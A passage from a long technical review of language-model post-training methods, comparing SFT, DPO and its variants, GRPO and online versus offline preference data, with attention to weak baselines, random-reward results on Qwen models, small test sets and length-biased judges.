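Spangher and colleagues tested only one model size. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters in about 240 runs. Li used the same code, optimiser and training problems throughout, taking the problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. SFT used the reference solutions, while DPO and its variants used pairs of the models' own attempts.

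Li's main scores count an answer only if it is in the expected format. A flexible check also accepts answers in other formats:

| Training | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| SGRPO (a form of GRPO) | 58.0% | Not run | Not run |

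On the strict scores, SimPO goes from worst at 1.5 billion parameters to best at 7 billion. Li concludes that developers should compare methods at the size they plan to release, because results from small models don't predict those from larger ones.

Much of SimPO's rise comes from the format of its answers. With the flexible check, DPO is the best of the five methods at 7 billion parameters and SimPO is fourth. SFT's fall is more convincing, because it was the best offline method at 1.5 billion parameters and the worst at 7 billion whichever check Li used. So the ranking does seem to change with model size, but the most striking change depends on how Li scored the answers.

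Format caused even more trouble for the 3-billion-parameter model. Before any training, it scored 10.7% on the strict check and 62.9% on the flexible one. No training method raised its strict score above 19%, well below the scores of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. These results mostly measure whether a model learned to format its answers correctly.

They also weaken one of Li's checks. At 7 billion parameters, Li used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, so LoRA rather than size could have changed the ranking. To rule this out, Li compared LoRA with full training at 3 billion parameters and found little difference. But because format dominated the scores, the comparison could easily have missed an effect on mathematical ability.

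The most important gap is that Li didn't run SGRPO, the online reinforcement learning method, on the two larger models, because each run needed two processors. SGRPO was slightly behind DPO at 0.5 billion parameters but 8.9 points ahead at 1.5 billion, where the model found enough correct solutions to learn from. The study doesn't show whether that lead would have grown or disappeared at the larger sizes.

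Li also tested five of the 1.5-billion-parameter models on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The spread between the best and worst methods was 0.54 points, compared with 19.3 points on GSM8K. With 5,000 problems and accuracy near 27%, each MATH score has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so the differences are too small to rank the methods.

These results don't show that the algorithm is unimportant for competition mathematics, because none of the runs used competition problems for training. After training on GSM8K, the models did about equally well on a harder test, but they might have differed more if Li had trained them on MATH. On three tests of general reasoning, every trained model's average stayed within 0.3 points of the starting model's, so the choice of training method couldn't have made much difference to those scores.

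### Twenty losses and five seeds

Li trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with plain DPO and with 19 variants of its loss function, using five random seeds for each. No variant was significantly better than plain DPO, which scored 49.8%. SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

But 11 of the variants had higher averages than DPO. The best, at 53.9%, was ORPO, which combines SFT with a preference term. Its lead over DPO had a p-value of 0.013, below the usual threshold of 0.05. But Li made 19 comparisons, and some would probably look impressive by chance. A Bonferroni correction for this lowered the threshold to 0.0026, which ORPO's lead did not meet.

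The correction is reasonable, but real improvements are very hard to detect with it when each method has five runs. A variant would need a true advantage of about 3.4 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of passing. Plain DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the advantage would have to be nearly 8 points. Li claims an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, but a power calculation gives about 2%.

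Taken alone, the ORPO comparison is consistent with a true lead of about 1 to 7 points. The lack of a significant winner doesn't show that the methods are all equal, and several variants could be better than DPO by enough for a developer to notice.

A programming error makes the uncertainty harder to judge. Li's code never passed the seed to the component that shuffled the training examples, so runs of the same method with different seeds were usually identical. Li fixed the error and retrained the five offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters with three seeds each. Their ranking stayed the same, but DPO's accuracy fell from 51.2% to 49.1% and SimPO's from 43.4% to 38.7%. The reruns at 3 billion parameters had only one or two seeds per method, and Li did none at 7 billion.

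The same error seems to have affected the comparison of variants. For 12 of the 20 methods, all five runs ended with exactly the same loss but different accuracy, which is hard to explain if the training was identical. The standard deviations behind Li's significance tests may therefore not measure what they are supposed to.

Li also used each variant's default settings instead of tuning them. For SimPO, these were β = 0.1 and a margin of 0.5. To reach that margin, the average log-probability per token must be 5 higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one, which makes its tokens about 150 times as likely on average. SimPO's poor result at 1.5 billion parameters may be due more to these settings than to the method, although it did well with the same settings at 7 billion.

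Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, found that the best settings even for plain DPO change with model size and the number of updates. He recommends tuning them for each model, dataset and goal. If he is right, some of the changes in Li's ranking could have come from keeping the settings fixed as the models grew.

Plain DPO is still a sensible place to start. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) compared it with four variants, IPO, KTO, ORPO and CPO, on two Amazon review-writing tasks. None was consistently better than DPO, and some were noticeably worse.

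Li estimates that model size changes the score by about 50 points, the broad type of training by 10, training online instead of offline by 9 and the loss function by 1. The last estimate is too low for Li's own data, in which the four preference losses differ at 7 billion parameters by up to 5.6 points on the strict check and 4.0 on the flexible one. The estimate for size is also less useful than it looks, because a 7-billion-parameter model costs much more to train and run than a 0.5-billion-parameter one, while changing the loss may cost nothing.

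### Why a small difference may grow

Those who think algorithms matter can reply that most of these experiments are too short. Li's whole study took about 235 GPU-hours. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 on reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. They found that this curve could predict how accuracy R grows with the computation C spent on training:

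R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting accuracy and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the computation needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose two methods both start at 20% with B = 1. The first is halfway from 20% to its ceiling of 50% after 1,000 GPU-hours, and the second is halfway to its ceiling of 60% after 3,000. At 1,000 hours, the first leads by 35% to 30%, so a researcher who stopped there would pick the wrong method. The second leads by 50% to 47% at 9,000 hours and by about 9 points at 100,000.

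Khatri and colleagues saw cases of this. Small batches looked better early in training but had a lower ceiling than large ones. Two newer losses, GSPO and CISPO, also reached a much higher ceiling than the GRPO-style loss the team started with. The team preferred CISPO, which had done badly in Li's study, scoring 5.2% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The two papers describe CISPO differently, so the algorithms tested may not have been quite the same.

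But their results partly support the other side. After combining their best choices into one recipe, they undid them one at a time in runs of up to 16,000 GPU-hours. Most of these versions, including the one that went back to the older loss, ended up near the same ceiling and differed mainly in how quickly they got there. A much larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation. So the loss can matter a lot when the recipe is weak but much less when it is good, and a better model still helps.

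These experiments compare ways of using the same checkable reward. Replacing that reward with a learned one is a bigger change than switching loss functions, because it affects which answers training reinforces and, as DeepSeek found, how long training can safely continue.

Evidence that data matters can also be evidence that the training signal matters. Ivison and colleagues split UltraFeedback by the strength of the models that wrote the responses, and average scores after DPO differed by less than a point. They concluded that GPT-4's judgments about which responses were better mattered more than the quality of the responses. Those judgments are part of the dataset, but they are also the training signal, which is what supporters of reward models and verifiers are arguing about.

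## Why papers that announce a winning method often claim too much

Papers that announce a better training method usually report real scores. But the winning method's lead may come from a badly tuned competing method, a bug, an unusual base model, a test that is too small or a judge that gives long answers higher scores. Researchers have documented cases of each.

### Rivals that nobody tuned

*HelpSteer* (2023), a paper from the chipmaker Nvidia, made one of the few direct comparisons of DPO with reinforcement learning available in late 2023. Reinforcement learning scored slightly higher on MT-Bench, a chat test that GPT-4 grades out of 10. But the two methods used different learning rates, which control how far each update moves the weights. The rate was a constant 9 × 10⁻⁶ in the DPO runs and a tenth of that in the reinforcement learning run. *Zephyr* (2023), which described one of the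 first successful open DPO models, used a peak rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, one eighteenth of the rate in *HelpSteer*'s DPO runs.

In *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert called the *HelpSteer* learning rate high and judged the comparison inconclusive. Other results support him. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) tried three rates for DPO between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, and the lowest worked best. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024) repeated Zephyr's recipe with a peak rate of 10⁻⁷, and its model scored 7.60 on MT-Bench, against Zephyr's 7.34. In the benchmark by Spangher and colleagues, DPO's best rate was 10⁻⁷ in all three set-ups. That was the lowest rate in their planned search, so a lower one might have done better.

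These studies show that Nvidia's original result is weak evidence of how well DPO performs at its best, but none of them reran the comparison at a lower rate, so they don't show that DPO would have won.

Even a team that tunes every method can stop tuning too early. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) studied this in deep reinforcement learning, the older field that trains networks to control things such as simulated robots. On continuous-control tasks, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 combinations of settings tried, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. A team could therefore tune until its scores levelled off and still rank the algorithms wrongly.

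### Rivals with a bug

Software bugs can also weaken a rival method, even when researchers haven't neglected it. In 2025, several papers proposed mixed-policy methods, which combine SFT and reinforcement learning in a single stage, and reported that these beat the usual sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced much of the advantage to two bugs in the software used to train the SFT baselines.

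The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a popular training library. When a batch is too large for a processor's memory, the software splits it into smaller pieces and adds up their gradients. In one memory-saving mode, DeepSpeed passed on only the gradient from the first piece, so the rest of the batch had no effect on training. The second bug gave too much weight to tokens in pieces that contained few tokens.

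Fixing both bugs raised the SFT model's average on six benchmarks from 48.3 to 54.0. The mixed-policy methods ran on different software, so the DeepSpeed bug had lowered only the SFT baseline they were compared with. With the SFT stage corrected, the usual sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0 on mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 53.2 for the best mixed-policy method.

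One of the papers instead had a poorly tuned SFT baseline, with a learning rate a tenth of what other teams used. Raising the rate and changing the batch size and schedule cut the new method's lead from 7.6 points to 2.1.

That same method, SRFT, still outscored the corrected sequence on three tests outside mathematics, 62.5 to 59.9. Limozin and colleagues also point out that a mixed stage might help after a proper SFT stage, a combination none of the papers had tried. So they overturned the published comparisons but didn't show that mixed training is useless.

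### One name for different procedures

Methods with the same name can involve different procedures. Spangher and colleagues' benchmark included an online form of DPO, and Xu and colleagues' programming results for PPO came from training with test-based rewards. A developer who picks a method by its name may run a procedure that the study never tested.

### Random rewards and the Qwen models

Much of the open research on RLVR has used one family of models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed why this is risky. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, replacing the usual reward with less and less informative ones. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

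| What the reward depended on | Gain on MATH-500, points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the untrained model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

On Llama and OLMo models, the uninformative rewards mostly left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. Shao and colleagues then tried two published methods, one that trains on the model's own majority votes and one that trains on a single example. Both worked well on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, failed on the others.

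The revised version of *Spurious Rewards* suggests that clipping explains how a model can learn from random rewards, even though every response has an expected advantage of zero. Suppose clipping stops GRPO from rewarding an increase once a token is 1.2 times as likely as before. A token with a probability of 0.05 reaches that limit at 0.06. A token at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping never limits its rise. Over many updates, random rewards could therefore favour whatever the model already tends to do. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues saw a similar drift in a toy problem with two equally good options. GRPO moved towards the option that the starting model was more likely to choose, while REINFORCE did not.

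Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reasoned by writing Python code in 65% of its answers, even though it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training, it wrote code in more than 90% of its answers. This increase explains only part of the gain in accuracy. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, using code every time would have raised overall accuracy only to 60.9%, a gain about half as large as the one random rewards produced.

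Another explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Neither model could complete any problems from a newer benchmark. When they trained and tested Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains.

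But memorisation can't fully explain the gains from random rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found such gains on logic puzzles that neither Qwen nor Llama appeared to have memorised. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 27.2% to 53.6%, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 60.4% to 69.2%. Wu, Wang and colleagues concluded that poor rewards work when the model is already good at the task. On a harder set of puzzles, correct rewards raised Qwen's score from 1.5% to 42.6%, while random rewards raised it only to 10.2%.

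Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) also found gains from random rewards outside the Qwen2.5 family in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, and calculated that the clipping effect is too small to teach the model anything useful. They argue that random rewards do less damage to a stronger model because it writes fewer wrong answers for them to reinforce.

That can't fully explain the results of a later experiment by Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They compared two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after it had begun training on more carefully chosen data. In each test, both versions learned from the same responses with the same random rewards. With responses from the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. With responses from the later version, the earlier one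 gained 2.9 and the later one gained 13.7. The later version gained more in both tests, so something about the model itself made it easier to improve.

Individual runs varied widely around the averages. In one group of 16 runs, the average gain was 4.5 points, but the best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%. Someone who had done only that run could have claimed that training with random rewards works very well.

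*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, describes the cause as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Whatever the cause, a large gain on Qwen2.5 isn't enough to show that a new method's reward contains useful information.

### How good was the model before training?

A simpler objection to some of these gains is that the starting scores were too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular 2025 papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and compared their starting scores with Qwen's official results and other standardised evaluations. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had in a better evaluation.

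One of their main sources was *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). Prabhu worked on both audits, so they aren't fully independent. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 64.3% on MATH-500, almost 15 points above the starting score in *Spurious Rewards*. Random rewards had brought the model to 70.8%, so with the higher starting score, the gain would shrink from 21.4 points to 6.5. Rewarding boxed answers had brought it to 63.2%, so that gain would disappear.

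*Mirage or Method?* may have the same problem. It reports that Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.8% on MATH-500 before training with random rewards and 57.5% after. Hochlehnert and colleagues got 64.6% from the same model without further training.

Base models are easy to underestimate because they haven't learned to answer in a chat format. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that putting questions into Qwen's official chat template substantially lowered the base models' scores. Reinforcement learning can then raise accuracy just by teaching the model to handle the template, a gain that a developer could get without any training by changing the prompt.

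But these subtractions compare scores from different evaluations. A better prompt or answer checker might have raised the trained model's score too. Finding out would require testing both models in the same way, which is why Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release their trained models and the models' individual answers. Until those tests are done, the audit gives good reason to doubt the size of the gains, but it can't show that the gains were zero.

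Hochlehnert and colleagues did retest many models that teams had released. They ran each one ten times on AIME and three times on MATH-500:

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Starting model | 28.7% | 84.9% |
| Open-RS1 | RL on R1-Distill | 28.9% | 85.1% |
| DeepScaleR | RL on R1-Distill | 37.0% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Starting model | 20.7% | 64.3% |
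| Oat-Zero | RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28.0% | 79.4% |

The Open-RS team reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but these disappeared in the retest. DeepScaleR's improvement remained, as did Oat-Zero's on MATH-500, even when compared with the higher starting score.

### Thirty questions

AIME has 30 questions a year (the two papers together), so a single extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. If a model has an accuracy of p on questions of this kind, the standard error of its score on n questions is

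√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model answers half of 30 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of about 9.1 points and a 95% margin of error of about 18 points. If two such models are tested separately, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 13 points, so one would have to lead by roughly 25 points to pass the usual significance test. For a 5-point lead to pass the same test, each model would have to answer about 770 questions. Fewer are enough if researchers compare the models question by question, since both usually do badly on the same questions.

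Running the test repeatedly averages out the luck in a model's answers, but not the luck in which 30 questions the examiners wrote. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for a test this small. The settings also have to match, since the same model's AIME score varied by up to 8 points between computer clusters.

Reporting only the best of several runs makes the problem worse. R1-Distill's AIME scores had a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 runs would score nearly 38%, about 9 points above the average. A team could test the unchanged model 20 times, report the best score and appear to match DeepScaleR.

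Chance during training also affects a method's results. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same training recipe with different random seeds, which changed the order of the examples and some initial weights. The results on a 1,000-question test varied about twice as much as expected from the usual margin of error.

*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) shows how this can affect a comparison. It proposes Cue-GRPO, a version of GRPO that gives more credit to unusual correct solutions, and compares it with the original on AIME problems:

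| Seed | One try, Cue-GRPO | One try, GRPO | 256 tries, Cue-GRPO | 256 tries, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.3% | 8.4% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| 42 (main experiment) | 8.6% | 7.6% | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| 123 | 8.2% | 8.7% | 46.7% | 44.4% |

With one try, the new method wins only in the main experiment. With 256 tries, it wins in all three runs. The paper is useful because it includes the two runs that weaken its one-try result. Three seeds aren't many, but they are enough to show that the 256-try result deserves more confidence.

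### Judges that like long answers

Chat responses can't be checked against an answer key, so researchers often ask a strong model to choose between two of them. These judges tend to prefer longer responses. Dubois and colleagues measured the effect in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) by comparing a version of GPT-4 with itself, which should give a win rate of 50%. One copy won 22.9% of the time when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked to be wordy. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

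A training method that produces longer answers can look better than it is. In Ahmadian and colleagues' dialogue test, for example, part of DPO's lead over PPO may have come from its much longer answers. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports the average length of each model's responses and a length-corrected win rate, which makes this effect easier to assess.

### The same problem in other fields

Other parts of machine learning have had the same problem. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic et al., 2018) compared several versions of generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images by trying to fool a second network. Most versions reached similar scores with enough tuning and repeated runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (Henderson et al., 2018) split runs of one algorithm with identical settings into two groups, and the averages looked like the results of two different algorithms.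 *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave et al., 2020) retested methods that teach a network to recognise similar images, and found that years of reported progress shrank to small improvements under equal conditions.

Publishing incentives probably contribute to overclaiming, though the evidence is indirect. Hochlehnert and colleagues blame rapid publication and races to top the benchmarks. Most of the papers that Chandak and colleagues criticised had between 50,000 and more than 500,000 views on X. Neither audit shows that anyone deliberately weakened a baseline.

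Ordinary habits could produce the same bias. A team whose new method fails will look for a bug, but it has less reason to look when the old method loses. Teams also copy baselines to save work. One of the mixed-policy papers took its SFT scores from an earlier paper and so repeated the error. Rerunning baselines isn't always expensive, however. Li estimates that the whole study of post-training algorithms cost about $705 in processor time.

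### When the sceptics claim too much

Critical studies can make the same mistakes. *A Sober Look* concludes that reinforcement learning brings only modest improvements and that SFT generalises better. But in its own results, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 51.7% to 73.5% on MATH-500. The best SFT models had also learned from solutions written by much stronger models, while the reinforcement learning models had to find their own. The comparison is therefore at least as much evidence for learning from a stronger model as it is for SFT.

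Its evidence of overfitting is also uncertain. Several trained models improved more on the 2024 AIME than on the 2025 one, but each test has only 30 questions, so some of the difference could come from which questions appeared each year.

Papers that report no difference between methods can also claim too much, as Li's comparison of DPO variants does. Some differences hold up under careful checking and are too large to dismiss as noise. In Limozin and colleagues' corrected experiments, adding reinforcement learning after SFT raised the mathematics average from 52.2 to 57.0, while the standard deviation between complete runs was at most 0.3. On Llama, this standard sequence beat the best mixed method by 22 points, though some of the mixed methods' scores came from papers that used a different prompt format.

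### What a sound claim needs

*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) handles unequal tuning well. It compares GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the model imitates its own correct answers. The simpler method got 27 tuning runs and GRPO got none, so nobody could attribute a win for GRPO to poor tuning of the simpler method, but a loss might just mean that GRPO needed tuning.

A claim that one method has beaten another on a given task should meet these conditions:

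- Both methods get the same tuning budget, or the old one gets more, and neither method's best setting is at the edge of the range searched.
- The paper states where the responses and rewards came from, and keeps them the same if it credits the update rule.
- The old method matches its best published results, preferably in a second piece of software.
- The researchers test the starting model with the prompt and answer checker that suit it best, then do the same for the trained models.
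- The gain appears in at least two families of models. In RLVR, a run with random rewards shows how much of it needs no information about the right answer.
- The test is large enough to detect the claimed difference, and the paper reports every training run instead of the best one.
- If a model judges the responses, the result still holds after a correction for length.
- Other people can download the trained models and their answers.

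A paper needs more than one such win to claim that its method has superseded another. The new method should do at least as well on the main tasks people use the old one for, at the model sizes they use and at a cost they can afford. If it wins only on mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the paper's title should say so.

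## Whether fresh samples matter more than the loss function

A developer who replaces ordinary DPO with GRPO changes both the update rule and the source of the responses. If fresh responses explain most of the improvement, the developer could keep DPO and give it new pairs.

### Why a fixed dataset stops helping

The usual argument for fresh responses is that they improve coverage, which is how well the data represent the kinds of response the policy now gives. Suppose a model asks the user a clarifying question in one response out of 1,000, and the best policy would do so in 20%. If a developer samples 10,000 pairs, only about 20 of the 20,000 responses contain a question. Training might then raise the rate to 10% but leave the policy asking many pointless questions. The old dataset has only about 20 examples that could help correct this, whereas just 100 new pairs would add about 20 more.

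DPO's weighting adds to the problem, because old pairs that the policy has learned to rank correctly have little effect on training, even if its current responses are bad.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) measure this in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* with a coverage coefficient, C. They describe each response by a list of features. C is the largest ratio, over all combinations of features, of the variance under the best policy to the variance under the policy that writes the data. A feature that appears with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p). In the example, C starts at about 160 (0.16 divided by 0.001) and falls to about 1.8 once the policy asks questions 10% of the time.

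Each round of DPO on fresh responses can therefore make the next round's data more informative. In the worst case, getting within a distance ε of the best policy takes at least about C/ε² pairs if they all come from the starting model. With fresh pairs, it takes about R²/ε² or C · log(R/ε), whichever is larger, where R limits how far the best policy can be from the starting one. If C is 160, R is 6 and ε is 0.1, it takes 16,000 old pairs or 3,600 fresh ones, ignoring constants. The proof assumes that the labels on new responses follow people's true preferences, but in practice they usually come from a reward model trained on old pairs.

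### One model with old, refreshed and fresh responses

Lanchantin and colleagues tested how fresh the responses need to be by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different values of s, the number of updates between refreshes. They first used mathematics problems with a verifier:

| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO (s = ∞) | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
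| Semi-online DPO (s = 100) | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Semi-online DPO (s = 10) | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO (s = 1) | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO (s = 1) | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 5 points on MATH-500, but it beat GRPO by only 0.6. Semi-online DPO, which refreshed the responses every 100 updates, worked as well as refreshing them after every update. The standard errors on MATH-500 are between 1.1 and 1.6 points, so the semi-online and online methods are roughly tied. But these errors come from sampling each trained model's answers 50 times, and they don't include random variation between training runs.

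For open-ended tasks, they used 1,000 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses. Refreshing every 100 updates was unstable here, so they tried 5 and 10 instead. Two versions of GPT-4 judged the results on two chat benchmarks:

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
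| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO (s = 10) | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO (s = 5) | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

(The paper's main table appears to swap the headings of the two middle columns, since a later table gives the same scores under the opposite labels.)

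Fresh responses made a much bigger difference on chat. On AlpacaEval, online DPO beat offline DPO by 29.9 points with one judge and 23.4 with the other. The loss mattered less. Online DPO beat GRPO in three of four comparisons and lost in the fourth.

The comparison on mathematics is flawed because offline DPO kept its original reference model, while the other DPO runs replaced theirs whenever they refreshed the responses. Replacing the reference model loosens the KL penalty, which could account for part of the 5-point gap. It can't explain the gap on chat, where no DPO run replaced its reference model.

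The chat scores may overstate how much the model improved. Responses grew longer during training because the reward model gave longer ones higher scores. Lanchantin and colleagues corrected for length when choosing which copy of the model to test, and AlpacaEval makes its own correction. With GPT-4o as the judge, the 8-billion-parameter model outscored Llama's 70-billion-parameter version on AlpacaEval by 62.8 to 43.5, even though the smaller model's accuracy on MATH-500 had fallen from 47.4% to 35.0%. Part of the gain probably comes from a style that both the reward model and the judges score highly.

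They also used online DPO to train on both kinds of task, either in sequence or together. GPT-4o judged the chat benchmarks:

| Training | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 58.7% | 32.9% | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0% | 15.0% | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7% | 30.4% | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3% | 13.2% | 78.8 | 61.2 |
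| Both together | 57.3% | 31.7% | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Training on chat last erased the model's earlier gains in mathematics, even though the chat responses were fresh, while mixing the tasks kept nearly all of those gains. The score of 78.8 on AlpacaEval isn't evidence that training on mathematics first helps with chat, because that run used 100,000 chat samples and the chat-only run had only 1,000 prompts.

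### Replaying another model's training

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, had already compared training on old responses (offline) with training on new ones (online), using the same loss, IPO, for both. They used four preference datasets and an 11-billion-parameter model in place of human judges. They tried several learning rates, KL penalties and run lengths for offline training but only one group of settings for online training. Online training still reached a higher peak on all four datasets.

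To test whether better coverage alone explained this, they saved every pair from an online run. Training a second copy of the starting model on these pairs in their original order repeats the run. When they shuffled the pairs, most of the advantage disappeared on three of the four datasets, even though the responses were the same. So it also matters when the policy sees a pair, presumably because a correction is most useful while the policy still makes that mistake. A little shuffling did no harm, which is consistent with the success of refreshing the samples every 100 updates on mathematics.

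But the result depended on the loss. When Tang and colleagues trained the policy only to imitate the better response in each pair, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. Even with IPO, the gap between shuffled data and online training shrank as the policy grew, on two of the three tasks with results clear enough to compare. Old responses may be a particular problem for contrastive losses and small models.

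Response quality didn't explain the gap either. Training on pairs generated by the final online policy, the strongest model available, barely improved the starting model. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better. Training on excellent responses that are unlike the policy's own may therefore improve it less than training on mediocre ones that resemble its own.

How much freshness matters also depends on the task. Tajwar and colleagues used PPO to train a model toward an artificial goal, writing the shortest possible responses, which the starting model rarely produced. Training reached this goal faster with fresher responses. When the goal was instead to match the average length in the dataset, freshness made little difference, because the starting model was already close. PPO could also make eight updates on each batch without doing noticeably worse, so a response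 can still be useful after one update.

### Why would relabelled responses help?

Fresh responses help with preferences, which is puzzling because the reward model that labels them learned only from the old pairs. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO and reward-model RL reach the same policy if training is perfect and both can represent the same rewards.

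In practice, online DPO beat offline DPO even when almost everything else was the same. The researchers trained Pythia models both ways to summarise Reddit posts, using identical settings and the same number of updates. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. Online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, whether they used the whole preference dataset or only part of it. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, so the advantage didn't come from having more data.

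In another test, the original pairs also came from the starting model, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Online DPO from that model then did about as well as offline DPO, as expected, since both used equally fresh responses. Training the offline DPO policy for another round, on its own responses, still improved it. The reward model had learned only from the original pairs, so neither people nor GPT-4o had to label anything new.

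Like Shi and colleagues, Swamy and colleagues think this works because judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model can learn a simple rule from relatively few pairs, and reinforcement learning then only has to search policies that do well under simple rules, while DPO has to search all policies. If they are right, reinforcement learning's advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing.

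Two experiments tested this. With two-word summaries, online training added only about 1 point. It added nothing when the score was ROUGE-L, which counts how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with one written by a person. Both results fit the theory, but both also have simpler explanations. A fixed dataset can cover most sensible two-word summaries. A reward model that isn't given the human summary will probably predict ROUGE-L badly, and fresh responses with bad labels shouldn't help under any theory.

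### How close GRPO is to DPO

If the source of the responses matters so much, the loss may matter less simply because the losses are so similar. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) works out how similar for right-or-wrong rewards. Suppose GRPO samples K responses, of which m are correct and n are wrong. Their normalised advantages are √(n/m) and −√(m/n). Ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, and treating each response as a single action, the update is

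(√(mn) / K) · (average ∇log π of the correct responses − average ∇log π of the wrong ones)

We get the same result by pairing every correct response with every wrong one and averaging

∇log π(correct) − ∇log π(wrong)

over the pairs, then multiplying by √(mn)/K. DPO's gradient contains the same difference, so only the weights are different. GRPO's weight depends on how many responses were correct. It is 0.5 if four out of eight were correct and 0.33 if only one was. DPO's weight depends on how well the policy already ranks the pair relative to the reference model.

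Even that difference disappears if the current policy replaces the reference model before every update, because all the implicit rewards are then zero and every pair gets the same weight. Lanchantin and colleagues set up online DPO this way for mathematics, so its updates were nearly the same as GRPO's, and it is unsurprising that the two methods tied. They also tried applying DPO to every correct-wrong pair in a group, and combining that loss with GRPO's, but neither made a substantial difference.

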